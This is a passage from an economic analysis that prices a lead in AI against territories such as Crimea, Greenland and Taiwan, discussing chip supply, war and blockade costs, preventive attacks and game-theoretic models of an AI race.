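The table uses a short lead of seven months, about what the United States has now, and a long lead of 24 months. The runner-up gets the same AI as the leader, but later. The leader's companies also earn extra profits from the rest of the world for ten years. This again assumes that AI companies keep 2.2 percent of what AI adds to world output, and that coming first shifts 80 percent of that to the leading country. In the explosive scenario the sum stops after ten years, because the gap between the two countries would otherwise grow without limit. By then a leader with a seven-month head start produces $129 trillion a year and the runner-up $113 trillion.

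| | Present value at 3% | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI, modest scenario, 7-month lead | $410 billion | $370 billion |
| AI, modest scenario, 24-month lead | $950 billion | $840 billion |
| AI, large scenario, 7-month lead | $2.8 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| AI, large scenario, 24-month lead | $6.3 trillion | $5.6 trillion |
| AI, explosive scenario, 7-month lead | $44 trillion | $38 trillion |
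| AI, explosive scenario, 24-month lead | $103 trillion | $88 trillion |
| Crimea and the Donbas, without the cost of the war | $290 billion | $175 billion |
| Crimea and the Donbas, after the cost of the war | −$210 billion | −$325 billion |
| Oil and gas of China's neighbours in the South China Sea | $94 billion | $74 billion |
| Spratly Islands, including protection of shipping | $37 billion | $24 billion |
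| Greenland | $3 billion | $5 billion |

The row for China's neighbours is generous because it assumes that China takes all their proved and probable reserves, sells the gas at the high Asian price, keeps 30 percent of the revenue as profit and starts at once. Neither South China Sea row includes the cost of a war or garrisons. Greenland is the only place that loses value at the lower discount rate, because its subsidy continues forever but its mines run out after 50 years.

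If the explosive scenario has a 5 percent chance, the large one 25 percent and the modest one 70 percent, a seven-month lead is worth $3.2 trillion on average at a 3 percent rate. About 70 percent of that comes from the explosive scenario, the least likely of the three.

The AI rows also leave out the cost of gaining and keeping a lead, while the price of a territory includes the cost of taking it. According to figures that CFR cites, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China, a difference of about $100 billion. If the United States had to spend $100 billion a year more than China for five years purely to keep its lead, the cost would be $460 billion in present value, which is more than a seven-month lead is worth in the modest scenario. The true cost is hard to estimate because companies would make much of this investment anyway to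 serve their customers, and the figures leave out the Chinese government's large spending.

### The break-even point

The next table gives the smallest lead that would be worth as much as each territory at a 3 percent rate. The first column of results assumes the lead lasts five years. The last two include only the domestic benefit of having AI earlier, which is about $32 billion for each month of lead in the modest scenario and $220 billion in the large one.

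| Territory | Yearly gain needed for five years | Lead needed, modest scenario | Lead needed, large scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea and the Donbas, without the cost of the war | $64 billion (0.21% of output) | 9 months | 6 weeks |
| Oil and gas of China's neighbours | $21 billion (0.07%) | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Spratly Islands | $8 billion (0.03%) | 5 weeks | 5 days |
| Greenland | $0.7 billion (0.002%) | 3 days | less than a day |

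In the large scenario, even the shortest measured lead, about four months, is worth more than any of the four territories. In the modest scenario, a seven-month lead is worth less than Crimea and the Donbas unless foreign profits make up the difference. The small lead, at $57 billion, would be worth more than Greenland and the Spratlys but less than Crimea and the Donbas.

The size of a country's economy matters too. A gain of $64 billion a year is 0.21 percent of output for a country that produces $30 trillion, but about 2.5 percent for Russia, which produces $2.5 trillion. Russia also had no realistic prospect of leading in AI when it invaded Ukraine, so it never had to choose between AI leadership and territory.

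A few assumptions can reverse the result. At a discount rate of 1 percent, Crimea and the Donbas would be worth $875 billion, excluding the cost of the war, while a seven-month lead in the modest scenario would be worth about $470 billion. Pricing minerals at their market value has an even larger effect. It would make Greenland worth $4.4 trillion, more than a seven-month lead in the large scenario.

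The value of leading in AI and the value of territory can also overlap. Capital Brief's *How Trump’s Greenland gambit fits into the AI arms race* suggests that the Trump administration's drive to lead in AI may explain its interest in Greenland as much as rare earths or influence in the Arctic do. If Greenland's minerals helped the United States keep its lead, part of the value of that lead would also be part of Greenland's value, and adding the two would count it twice. That part is small for now because Greenland has so few working mines.

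### Common mistakes

People often overstate the value of leading in AI by comparing a gain for the whole world with one country's land, even though the world gain is estimated to be the same whichever country wins. The National (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. That is $8.7 trillion a year on the IMF's figure of $123.6 trillion for world output, which makes any disputed island look trivial. The US share would be about $2.2 trillion. If the gain builds up evenly over the ten years, having AI seven months before a rival accounts for about $130 billion a year of that.

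Others count a company's revenue as a gain to its country. Graylin (2026) writes in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that many heads of AI labs and their investors believe the first lab to build AGI will collect roughly all the world's white-collar wages, about $30 trillion a year. He finds the same belief in the share prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it in business software. Since the world spends only $5 to $6 trillion a year on software and IT, Graylin concludes that the rest must be wages. But if an American firm pays an American AI company $100 billion that it used to pay American workers, the country is no richer until those workers produce something else.

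Revenue can also understate gains. In Graylin's example, AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, and competition cuts the price of a loaf from $4 to 40 cents. The bakeries' total sales don't change, even though people have far more bread. One can check a revenue-based estimate by asking who the customers are, because sales to foreigners bring money into the country, while sales at home mostly move it between residents.

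Treating second place as worth nothing, as Trump did when he said there would probably be no second place, inflates the estimated prize more than any other mistake. In the large scenario, at a 3 percent rate, it multiplies the domestic part of the prize for a seven-month lead by almost 60. The resulting estimate is the same however long the lead is, and it would be close to right only if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage.

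Comparing a stock with a flow is so common that readers take it as plain description. The National wrote that Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, had created more wealth than Germany's annual output when its market value passed $5 trillion. But Germany produces about $5.3 trillion every year. At a 3 percent discount rate, owning that output forever would be worth $177 trillion, so Nvidia was worth about 3 percent as much as Germany. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison between a fall in share prices and France's annual GDP. Two such figures are in the same units only if both are per year or neither is.

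Finally, many estimates ignore the possibility that a state may try to lead and fail, or hold back and lead anyway. A programme that raises the chance of leading from 50 to 70 percent is worth a fifth of the prize, or about $550 billion for a seven-month lead in the large scenario.

Gaining the lead in AI could also end in disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists loss of control among three dangers of a race and describes it as the one policymakers know least about. This danger does not show up in forecasts of output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as expecting that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Even without putting a value on lives, an output of $30 trillion a year forever is worth $1,000 trillion at a 3 percent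 discount rate. If seeking the lead adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of losing all of it, the expected loss is $3 trillion, which is more than a seven-month lead is worth in the large scenario.

### What share prices measure

Share prices are too unstable to replace these assumptions, even though investors have already put a price on the AI companies and lose money if they get it wrong. Nvidia was worth a record $5.78 trillion on 6 October 2026 and $4.39 trillion on 5 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. Chief executive Jensen Huang stepped down a week later, and by 20 November the shares had fallen to about half their highest price of the year. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the company gained nearly $1 trillion in value in a day, then lost $233 billion of that the next day.

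Anthropic went public that month at $83 a share. Within a week the price was below $75, and the company's value had briefly dipped under $1 trillion, The Irish Times reported. The seven largest US technology companies together lost more than $4 trillion in six weeks. If share prices measured the prize, it would have shrunk in those six weeks by more than a seven-month lead is worth in the large scenario.

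Most of the reasons analysts gave had little to do with who was ahead. They mentioned rising interest rates, new tariffs, doubts about how companies would finance their data centres, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Interest rates alone can move prices a lot, because much of an AI company's value comes from profits expected many years from now. If investors expect profits to grow by 3 percent a year for ever, a company is worth its yearly profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and 3 percent. Raising the discount rate from 6 to 7 percent cuts that value from 33 times the yearly profit to 25 times, a fall of a quarter.

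Even a steadier share price wouldn't measure the value to a state, because it reflects what shareholders, including those abroad, expect to earn and leaves out what customers gain. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet, became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, worth about $555 billion. Its shares then fell by more than 85 percent, Graylin writes, and didn't return to their peak until December 2025. The internet's value to the United States did not collapse in the same way.

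Price changes on days with news about the AI lead would be better evidence than price levels. Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025 after DeepSeek released its reasoning model. But DeepSeek had also shown that good models might need fewer chips, which would have been bad news for Nvidia even if an American company had shown it.

### Whether to compare them in money

Putting a dollar value on a goal makes sense only if some sum would make up for losing it. Governments don't always reason that way. A government may put one goal first and consider others only when its options serve that goal equally well. If Beijing ranks reunification with Taiwan first in this way, no gain from AI could compensate for giving it up. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping pressed Trump to oppose Taiwan's independence explicitly, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s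 Big Xi Meeting Produces Single Laughable Takeaway*. That is evidence that Beijing cares a great deal about Taiwan, but not that it would sacrifice everything else for it. China has claimed the island since 1949 without invading it, so its leaders evidently weigh reunification against other goals.

National survival is the more plausible example of a goal that matters more than money. If a government thinks a rival with a decisive lead in AI could destroy it, the table is of little use because it counts only income. The same is true for land that a state needs to defend itself. The state would then do better to compare how much coming second in AI would increase the risk to its survival with how much giving up the land would.

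Output is an awkward measure even for people who care only about living standards. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP isn't really a quantity. Statisticians compare baskets of goods over time, and the baskets change as new goods appear. He also said new goods can reverse the usual link between how rich people are and how much consumption they will give up for safety. If AI makes life much better in ways people must survive to enjoy, they might accept less risk for an extra trillion dollars than they would today.

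The people who decide whether to seek a lead may also not be those who gain from it. In July 2025, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reported that the call to beat China came largely from the AI industry, which had direct access to the White House through David Sacks. Owners of AI companies collect the profits from a lead, while everyone shares the risk and taxpayers pay for part of the effort. A lead can therefore be worth seeking for the owners even when it isn't for the country, much as the Falklands were for Argentina's junta.

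Self-interest explains less of what happened in 2026. By September, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were urging developers to slow down, but Trump refused, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He may have valued the lead more highly than they did, or feared the danger less.

Measured in money, leading in AI is worth more than any of the places priced here if AI raises output by 10 percent. If AI raises output by only 1.5 percent, leading is still worth more than Greenland or the Spratlys before subtracting the cost of staying ahead, but that cost could cancel out the whole prize. Most of these places are worth so little that they are easy to exceed. A prize of $2.8 trillion is about what a $30 trillion economy produces in five weeks.

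## Taiwan, a territory on which AI leadership depends

Unlike Greenland or the Donbas, Taiwan couldn't change hands without affecting the AI race, because its factories make most of the chips that the leading AI companies use. A country that took Taiwan, or cut it off, might change who wins. Control of Taiwan is therefore partly a means to AI leadership, as well as a goal that competes with it.

Taiwan would be valuable even as an ordinary province. In February 2026 its government expected output to pass $1 trillion that year, or about $44,000 per person (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast raised to 7.71% for 2026* (2026)). Demand for AI has since raised the growth forecast to 13.28 percent, which would be the fastest growth in almost half a century (The Standard's *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate in nearly* (2026)). If a new owner could keep a tenth of $1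 trillion in output, or $100 billion, each year, that income would be worth $3.3 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate. This is more than ten times the value of Crimea and the Donbas before subtracting the cost of the war, and more than a seven-month lead in AI is worth in the large scenario.

A conqueror probably couldn't collect Taiwan's income. Taiwan expects to export $904 billion of goods in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026), and TSMC gets 75 percent of its revenue from North American customers, who would be among the first to leave. Much of Taiwan's income also comes from AI hardware, so its value as territory overlaps with the value of leading in AI, as Greenland's could.

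### How much the world depends on Taiwan's chips

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips range from about 60 to more than 90 percent, depending on which chips count as advanced. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations instead of storing data. An older estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group is 92 percent for logic chips below 10 nanometres. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Nearly all of TSMC's newest, 2-nanometre chips come from Taiwan, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026).

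AI depends almost entirely on Taiwan. Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for AI chips and relies on Taiwan to make or package all of them, according to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* (2026). AMD, Google and Amazon also depend on TSMC for their AI chips. Six Taiwanese companies control more than 90 percent of the production of AI servers, the machines that hold the chips.

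The US government has spent years trying to move this production. On 4 December 2026 Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC first planned to spend $12 billion there. It now plans to spend $265 billion on ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Only one factory is producing chips so far. The table shows the timetable for the first three factories, taken from Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

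| Arizona factory | Technology | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometres | from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres and its successor, A16 | by the end of the decade |

TSMC's Arizona factories will stay several years behind those in Taiwan, partly because Taiwan wants them to. Taiwanese rules keep the company's foreign factories at least two generations behind those at home, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*. TSMC also has a practical reason to start new processes in Taiwan, because the work requires hundreds of engineers to travel between its sites there. Its finance chief said bringing the newest technology abroad would take at least a year even if the company hurried (The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs*).

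Most chips from Arizona still go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, as Domino Theory points out. Until the packaging plants open, a blockade of Taiwan would stop many American-made chips too. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona. Even with all the projects under way, the United States would account for only about 10 percent of the world's chip output by 2030, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

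### The cost of a war or blockade

The best-known estimate, published by Bloomberg Economics in 2024, is that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion and a blockade about $5 trillion (summarized in MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait*, 2024). The February 2026 update puts the cost of a war at $10.6 trillion. The table shows the loss of GDP in the first year.

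| | War between the US and China | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Bloomberg Economics adds up the damage from missing chips, disrupted trade and a financial shock. Missing chips have the largest industrial effect. Its economists assume that factories cut production in line with the shortage, because one missing part can stop a whole assembly line, and then trace the effects on suppliers such as metal producers. They also assume that a war ends all trade between the United States and China, disrupts ports across East Asia and leads US allies to put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. They model a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The 40 percent loss for Taiwan is an assumption taken from other modern wars.

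Lost chips directly account for roughly 31 percent of the $10.6 trillion total in a war, and about 40 percent of the total in a blockade. These estimates assume that China has a third of the almost $6 trillion that chip-using industries produce each year, and that advanced electronics makes up a third of that production. In a war, output outside China falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in the other industries, while China's output falls by 30 percent, for a direct loss of about $3.3 trillion. In a blockade, output falls by 60 percent in advanced electronics and 30 percent in the other industries, for a direct loss of $2.4 trillion. Knock-on losses at suppliers would raise both shares.

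Replacing the chips wouldn't save that whole amount. When a chip shortage and a collapse in trade hit the same industry, the model counts only the larger loss, so the trade loss would remain even if Arizona could supply every chip. Moving production therefore protects the United States much better from a blockade than from a war.

Other estimates measure different things. A 2022 report for the US chip industry forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11 percent, according to Jacobs, well above Bloomberg's 6.6 percent for a full war. Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would cost companies that use Taiwanese chips up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue, not counting the effects on their suppliers and the financial markets.

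Bloomberg's total could be too low. It leaves out a ban on Chinese exports of critical minerals, and a crisis could end the AI boom in share prices. Bloomberg also assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons or attacks the American or Chinese mainland. But the total could also be too high, because its economists count a full year of disruption although they think a war might last only a few months.

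### Beijing's older reasons

China would want Taiwan even if the island made no chips. Every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification a central goal, and Xi Jinping treats it as essential to the Communist Party's legitimacy. Taiwan is also part of the chain of islands from Japan to the Philippines that limits the Chinese navy's reach. In 1996 China and the United States had a military crisis over Taiwan, long before anyone trained an AI model on Taiwanese chips.

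Bloomberg Economics thinks the most likely cause of an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to declare independence or otherwise separate permanently. It considers war unlikely for now, because China's military is largely untested and a failed invasion could be a disaster for the Communist Party. AI could make war more likely by changing what Beijing expects to gain or lose by waiting, even if it doesn't give Beijing a new goal.

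### What a larger AI prize does to China's choices

Seizing TSMC would be a poor way to win the AI race. Fighting would cut its factories off from foreign engineers, equipment and software updates, so Domino Theory concludes that "a seized TSMC is a destroyed TSMC". But in May 2022 Chen Wenling, a former chief economist at a government-linked think tank, publicly argued that China should seize the company if the West imposed sanctions.

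Destroying the factories or cutting them off could help China even if it gained no chips. In 2025 China made the equivalent of about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, while American companies produced about 4 million, or 25 times as many, nearly all of them in Taiwan. If Taiwan supplied 90 percent of the American chips and then stopped, American production would fall to 2.5 times China's. If the war also cut Chinese production by 30 percent, it would be about 3.6 times China's.

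American companies would still have millions of chips in their data centres, so their lead wouldn't disappear at once. But the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. That is almost three times the present lead in AI models.

China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so Bloomberg's figures imply that a war would cost it $2.2 trillion in the first year and a blockade $1.8 trillion. If crippling Taiwan raised China's chance of leading in AI from zero to 50 percent, the expected gain would be half the value of a seven-month lead. For an economy of China's size, that is about $0.9 trillion in the large scenario and $15 trillion in the explosive one. On money alone, an attack would make sense only to leaders who expected explosive growth. Even then, this calculation overstates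 the case for an attack, because a global chip shortage would also delay AI's benefits for China.

China could instead let the United States do the expensive work and copy the results. RAND researcher Karl Mueller describes this strategy in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If Beijing expects to use AI better than the Americans do, stopping American progress would be counterproductive. The strategy would fit the fast copying of the past two years and China's emphasis on using AI in its factories.

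US export controls weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. A country that can buy Taiwan's best AI chips would lose them if it attacked, but the controls already keep most of them out of China. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article from Rhodium Group, describes how Washington could tighten its controls to stay ahead and China could look for ways to hurt the United States in return, with the Taiwan Strait as one of the places where it might do so. In a policy game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely as a result.

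The game is weak evidence, since the moderator decided the odds. The record since Washington introduced broad chip controls in October 2022 is mixed. China has held larger and more aggressive military exercises around Taiwan, but it has answered the controls mostly with economic measures, such as banning American AI chips from state-funded data centres and paying for a chip industry of its own. China still needs Taiwan's ordinary chips, and losing them is the main reason a blockade would cost it 8.9 percent of its GDP, almost three times the share the United States would lose.

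### What it does to America's choices

As long as the chip factories are in Taiwan, the United States has more reason to defend the island the more AI leadership is worth. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, made this case in November 2026 when he called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in the contest with China (China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026)). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* likewise recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to argue for stability, both in Beijing and at home.

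Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the United States about $2.1 trillion in the first year, so lowering the yearly chance of one by one percentage point would be worth about $21 billion a year.

Some Americans draw the opposite lesson. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns against the United States being drawn into a war over chips. Trump has accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip business and pressed it to move production to the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted half of the chips for American customers to be made domestically, and the government later settled on a goal of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States.

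US officials say that tying Taiwan's industry to the American economy makes the island more worth defending. Shared investments do have that effect, but a second source of chips also makes losing Taiwan's supply less harmful to the United States. The United States would still have other reasons to defend Taiwan, including its credibility with Japan and South Korea, but a president who valued the island mainly for its chips would have less reason to defend it.

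If Beijing wants unification, it has a reason to wait until Arizona can replace more of Taiwan's chip production, because Washington may then be less willing to fight. But if it wants to stop an American lead in AI, it has a reason to act before then, while an attack on Taiwan would do more damage to the American chip supply. If American companies got 40 percent of their 4 million chips at home, losing Taiwan would leave them with ten times as many chips as China produces, instead of 2.5 times as many.

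### Testing the silicon shield

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield" for the idea that Taiwan's technology exports protect it from attack. He argued that the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off a supply they needed. Later versions of the argument also rely on China's own need for Taiwan's chips.

China's behaviour gives limited support to the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it. China has held seven major exercises around Taiwan since August 2022, while the world's need for Taiwanese chips has grown quickly. If that need deterred all military pressure, the exercises should have become rarer. It may still deter an invasion, but China also refrained from invading for decades before Taiwan made advanced chips. The American navy and the difficulty of landing an army on the island can by themselves explain that restraint.

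Some of Taiwan's leaders doubt the "silicon shield." Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi has said he is "not a true believer" in it, because Taiwan's geography and democracy mattered to other countries before its chips did. President Lai Ching-te also argues that American support is older than the chip industry. But in polls that Domino Theory cites, most Taiwanese think that moving production abroad weakens the shield, and more than 80 percent see TSMC's American investments as a response to US pressure. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes how the government is also building up a drone industry to deter Beijing.

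Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the shield to stay strong until the end of the decade because the most important factories will still be in Taiwan. He is probably right about how much an attack would hurt the rest of the world. It is less certain that the factories protect Taiwan, because losing them would hurt the United States, which makes them an obvious target for a state that wants to slow American AI.

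### Would a state strike first?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a race for AGI, a state could carry one out without involving Taiwan, by bombing data centres, sabotaging power stations or assassinating researchers. Mueller also lists chip factories among the possible targets.

RAND's main study of the question is Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider four things that would affect a government's decision:

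- how large and fast a shift in power it expects
- whether an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

From three scenarios, they conclude that the chance of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI has seen what it can do and may have better weapons, while a state without it would have to start a war based on a forecast of what AGI could do. If so, the leader is more likely to attack than the runner-up, and it would be more likely to target the runner-up's laboratories and data centres than Taiwan.

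The four conditions mostly favour Chinese restraint today. The American lead is measured in months, and an attack on Taiwan would delay American AI without ending it, cost trillions of dollars and risk nuclear war. Beijing might judge differently if it saw American AI rapidly improving itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

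The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection, thinks the fear behind a preventive attack is mistaken. In his view, AGI would give its owner little power to coerce China or the United States, because a nuclear power could hide its missiles and use decoys, and no rival could rehearse a perfect first strike under real conditions. But Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly expects to lose the nuclear deterrent has the same reason to attack as one who is right.

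Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in the RAND study's finding that attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Explaining AI's potential to governments could therefore make war more likely (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing on this basis, because the decisive military power that supporters of a race hope to win also gives a rival a reason to attack first. A leader who tells the world that second place is worth nothing strengthens that reason.

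Sabotage is a more likely response than open war because it is cheaper and easier to deny. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to disable any rival project that threatens to give one country a monopoly. States would start with spying, then use insiders to tamper with a model or a chip factory, and attack openly only as a last resort. A cyberattack on TSMC would fit this pattern, since it could reduce the supply of chips without an invasion. It would also hurt Chinese companies that use those chips.

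Spreading factories and data centres across more places would make sabotage and bombing less rewarding. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this kind of resilience whether or not the United States wins the race. The Arizona factories contribute to it, even though they may weaken America's commitment to Taiwan. The leading state could also try to reduce its rival's fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that convincing a rival it would not be "trampled" might be enough to keep it from starting a war, though the rival would have to believe the promise while the leader's power was still growing.

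## How the prize enters a model of the race

A state that holds back relies on its rival to do the same, which is riskier the more it would lose by coming second. Several researchers have modeled this choice mathematically. Their models can be compared by how much coming first matters in each, measured by the winner's advantage. This is the gap between the payoffs for coming first and second, as a share of the winner's payoff. It is 1 if the runner-up gets nothing and 0 if both get the same.

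### Trading safety for speed

Most later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, designed for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

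score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its hostility if another team's AI works. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with a hostility of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Hostility in this model therefore equals the winner's advantage.

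Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities. To overtake the leader, the second team has to cut its safety to the leader's level minus the gap in capability. Its payoff from winning that way is:

leader's safety − capability gap

If it lets the leader win, its payoff is:

(1 − hostility) × leader's safety

The two are equal when:

leader's safety = capability gap ÷ hostility

The leader cuts its safety to the gap between the teams divided by their hostility, because if it were any safer, the second team would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. With a gap of 0.3 and a hostility of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the hostility doubles the leader's safety and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent. Once the gap is at least as large as the hostility, the leader can be completely safe.

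When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level, up to a limit of 1:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (hostility × number of teams)

Armstrong and colleagues also solve a case in which each team knows only its own capability. The table applies their formulas with a maximum capability of 2. At that value, the most skilled team could take full precautions and still beat the least skilled team, even if that team took none.

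| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, hostility 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, information about how the teams compare can also make it more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Without that information, a team has to choose one safety level for every race it might be in, including those it would win or lose anyway.

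There are exceptions. If skill matters little and hostility is low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that doesn't need to take risks.

The last column comes closest to describing the United States and China, since public tests show roughly how far apart their models are. The warning about information applies to knowledge of a rival's capabilities. It doesn't cover checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement, because this model of the race includes no agreements.

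### The threshold for a pause

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival one completely hates. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit. They consider two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and describe the contest with four numbers:

- the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard
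- the winner's advantage
- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about the technology, which determines how much a small advantage in speed improves a state's chance of winning

In their model, Roussel and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if the winner is a state that raced, a number they base on surveys of AI researchers. The median researcher puts the chance of human extinction at about 5 percent, but the 15 percent also covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The surveys are about AI in general, but Roussel and colleagues apply the number only to racing and assume that pausing carries no risk.

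A state's expected payoff is:

chance of winning × (own safety − own risk × C) + chance of losing × (rival's safety × (1 − W) − rival's risk × C)

W is the winner's advantage and C is the loss from a catastrophe. A state that races has a safety of 0.85 and a risk of 0.15, and one that pauses has a safety of 1 and a risk of 0.

Take two equally capable states, a winner's advantage of 1 and a low uncertainty of 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the appendix to the paper gives its chance as:

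1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.15 ÷ 0.1)) = 0.818, or about 82 percent

One can now find the cost of catastrophe at which a state would rather join its rival in pausing than race alone:

- both pause: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- one races alone: 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C) = 0.695 − 0.123 × C

If C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, is above about 1.59, neither state gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping.

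If the runner-up gets 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the winner's advantage falls to 0.7. Pausing together is then worth 0.65 to each state, and racing alone is worth 0.750 − 0.123 × C, where C is the loss from a catastrophe. The pause is therefore stable when C is above 0.81, roughly half the threshold when the runner-up gets nothing.

If the rival is already racing, pausing is much harder to justify. With a winner's advantage of 1, joining the race raises a state's chance of winning from 18 to 50 percent, but the chance of catastrophe only from 12 to 15 percent. The state would pause only if a catastrophe were at least 8.86 times as bad as a safe win is good. With a winner's advantage of 0.7, that threshold falls to 5.91 times.

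| Two equal states | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |
| Winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |

Uncertainty also helps (last row). When it doubles, a state that races alone wins only 68 percent of the time, so it gains less from taking risks.

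Roussel and colleagues call the three outcomes in the table Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. For equal states, Preemption is the prisoner's dilemma and Trust is the trust game. In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so damaging that each state pauses without any assurance that the other will.

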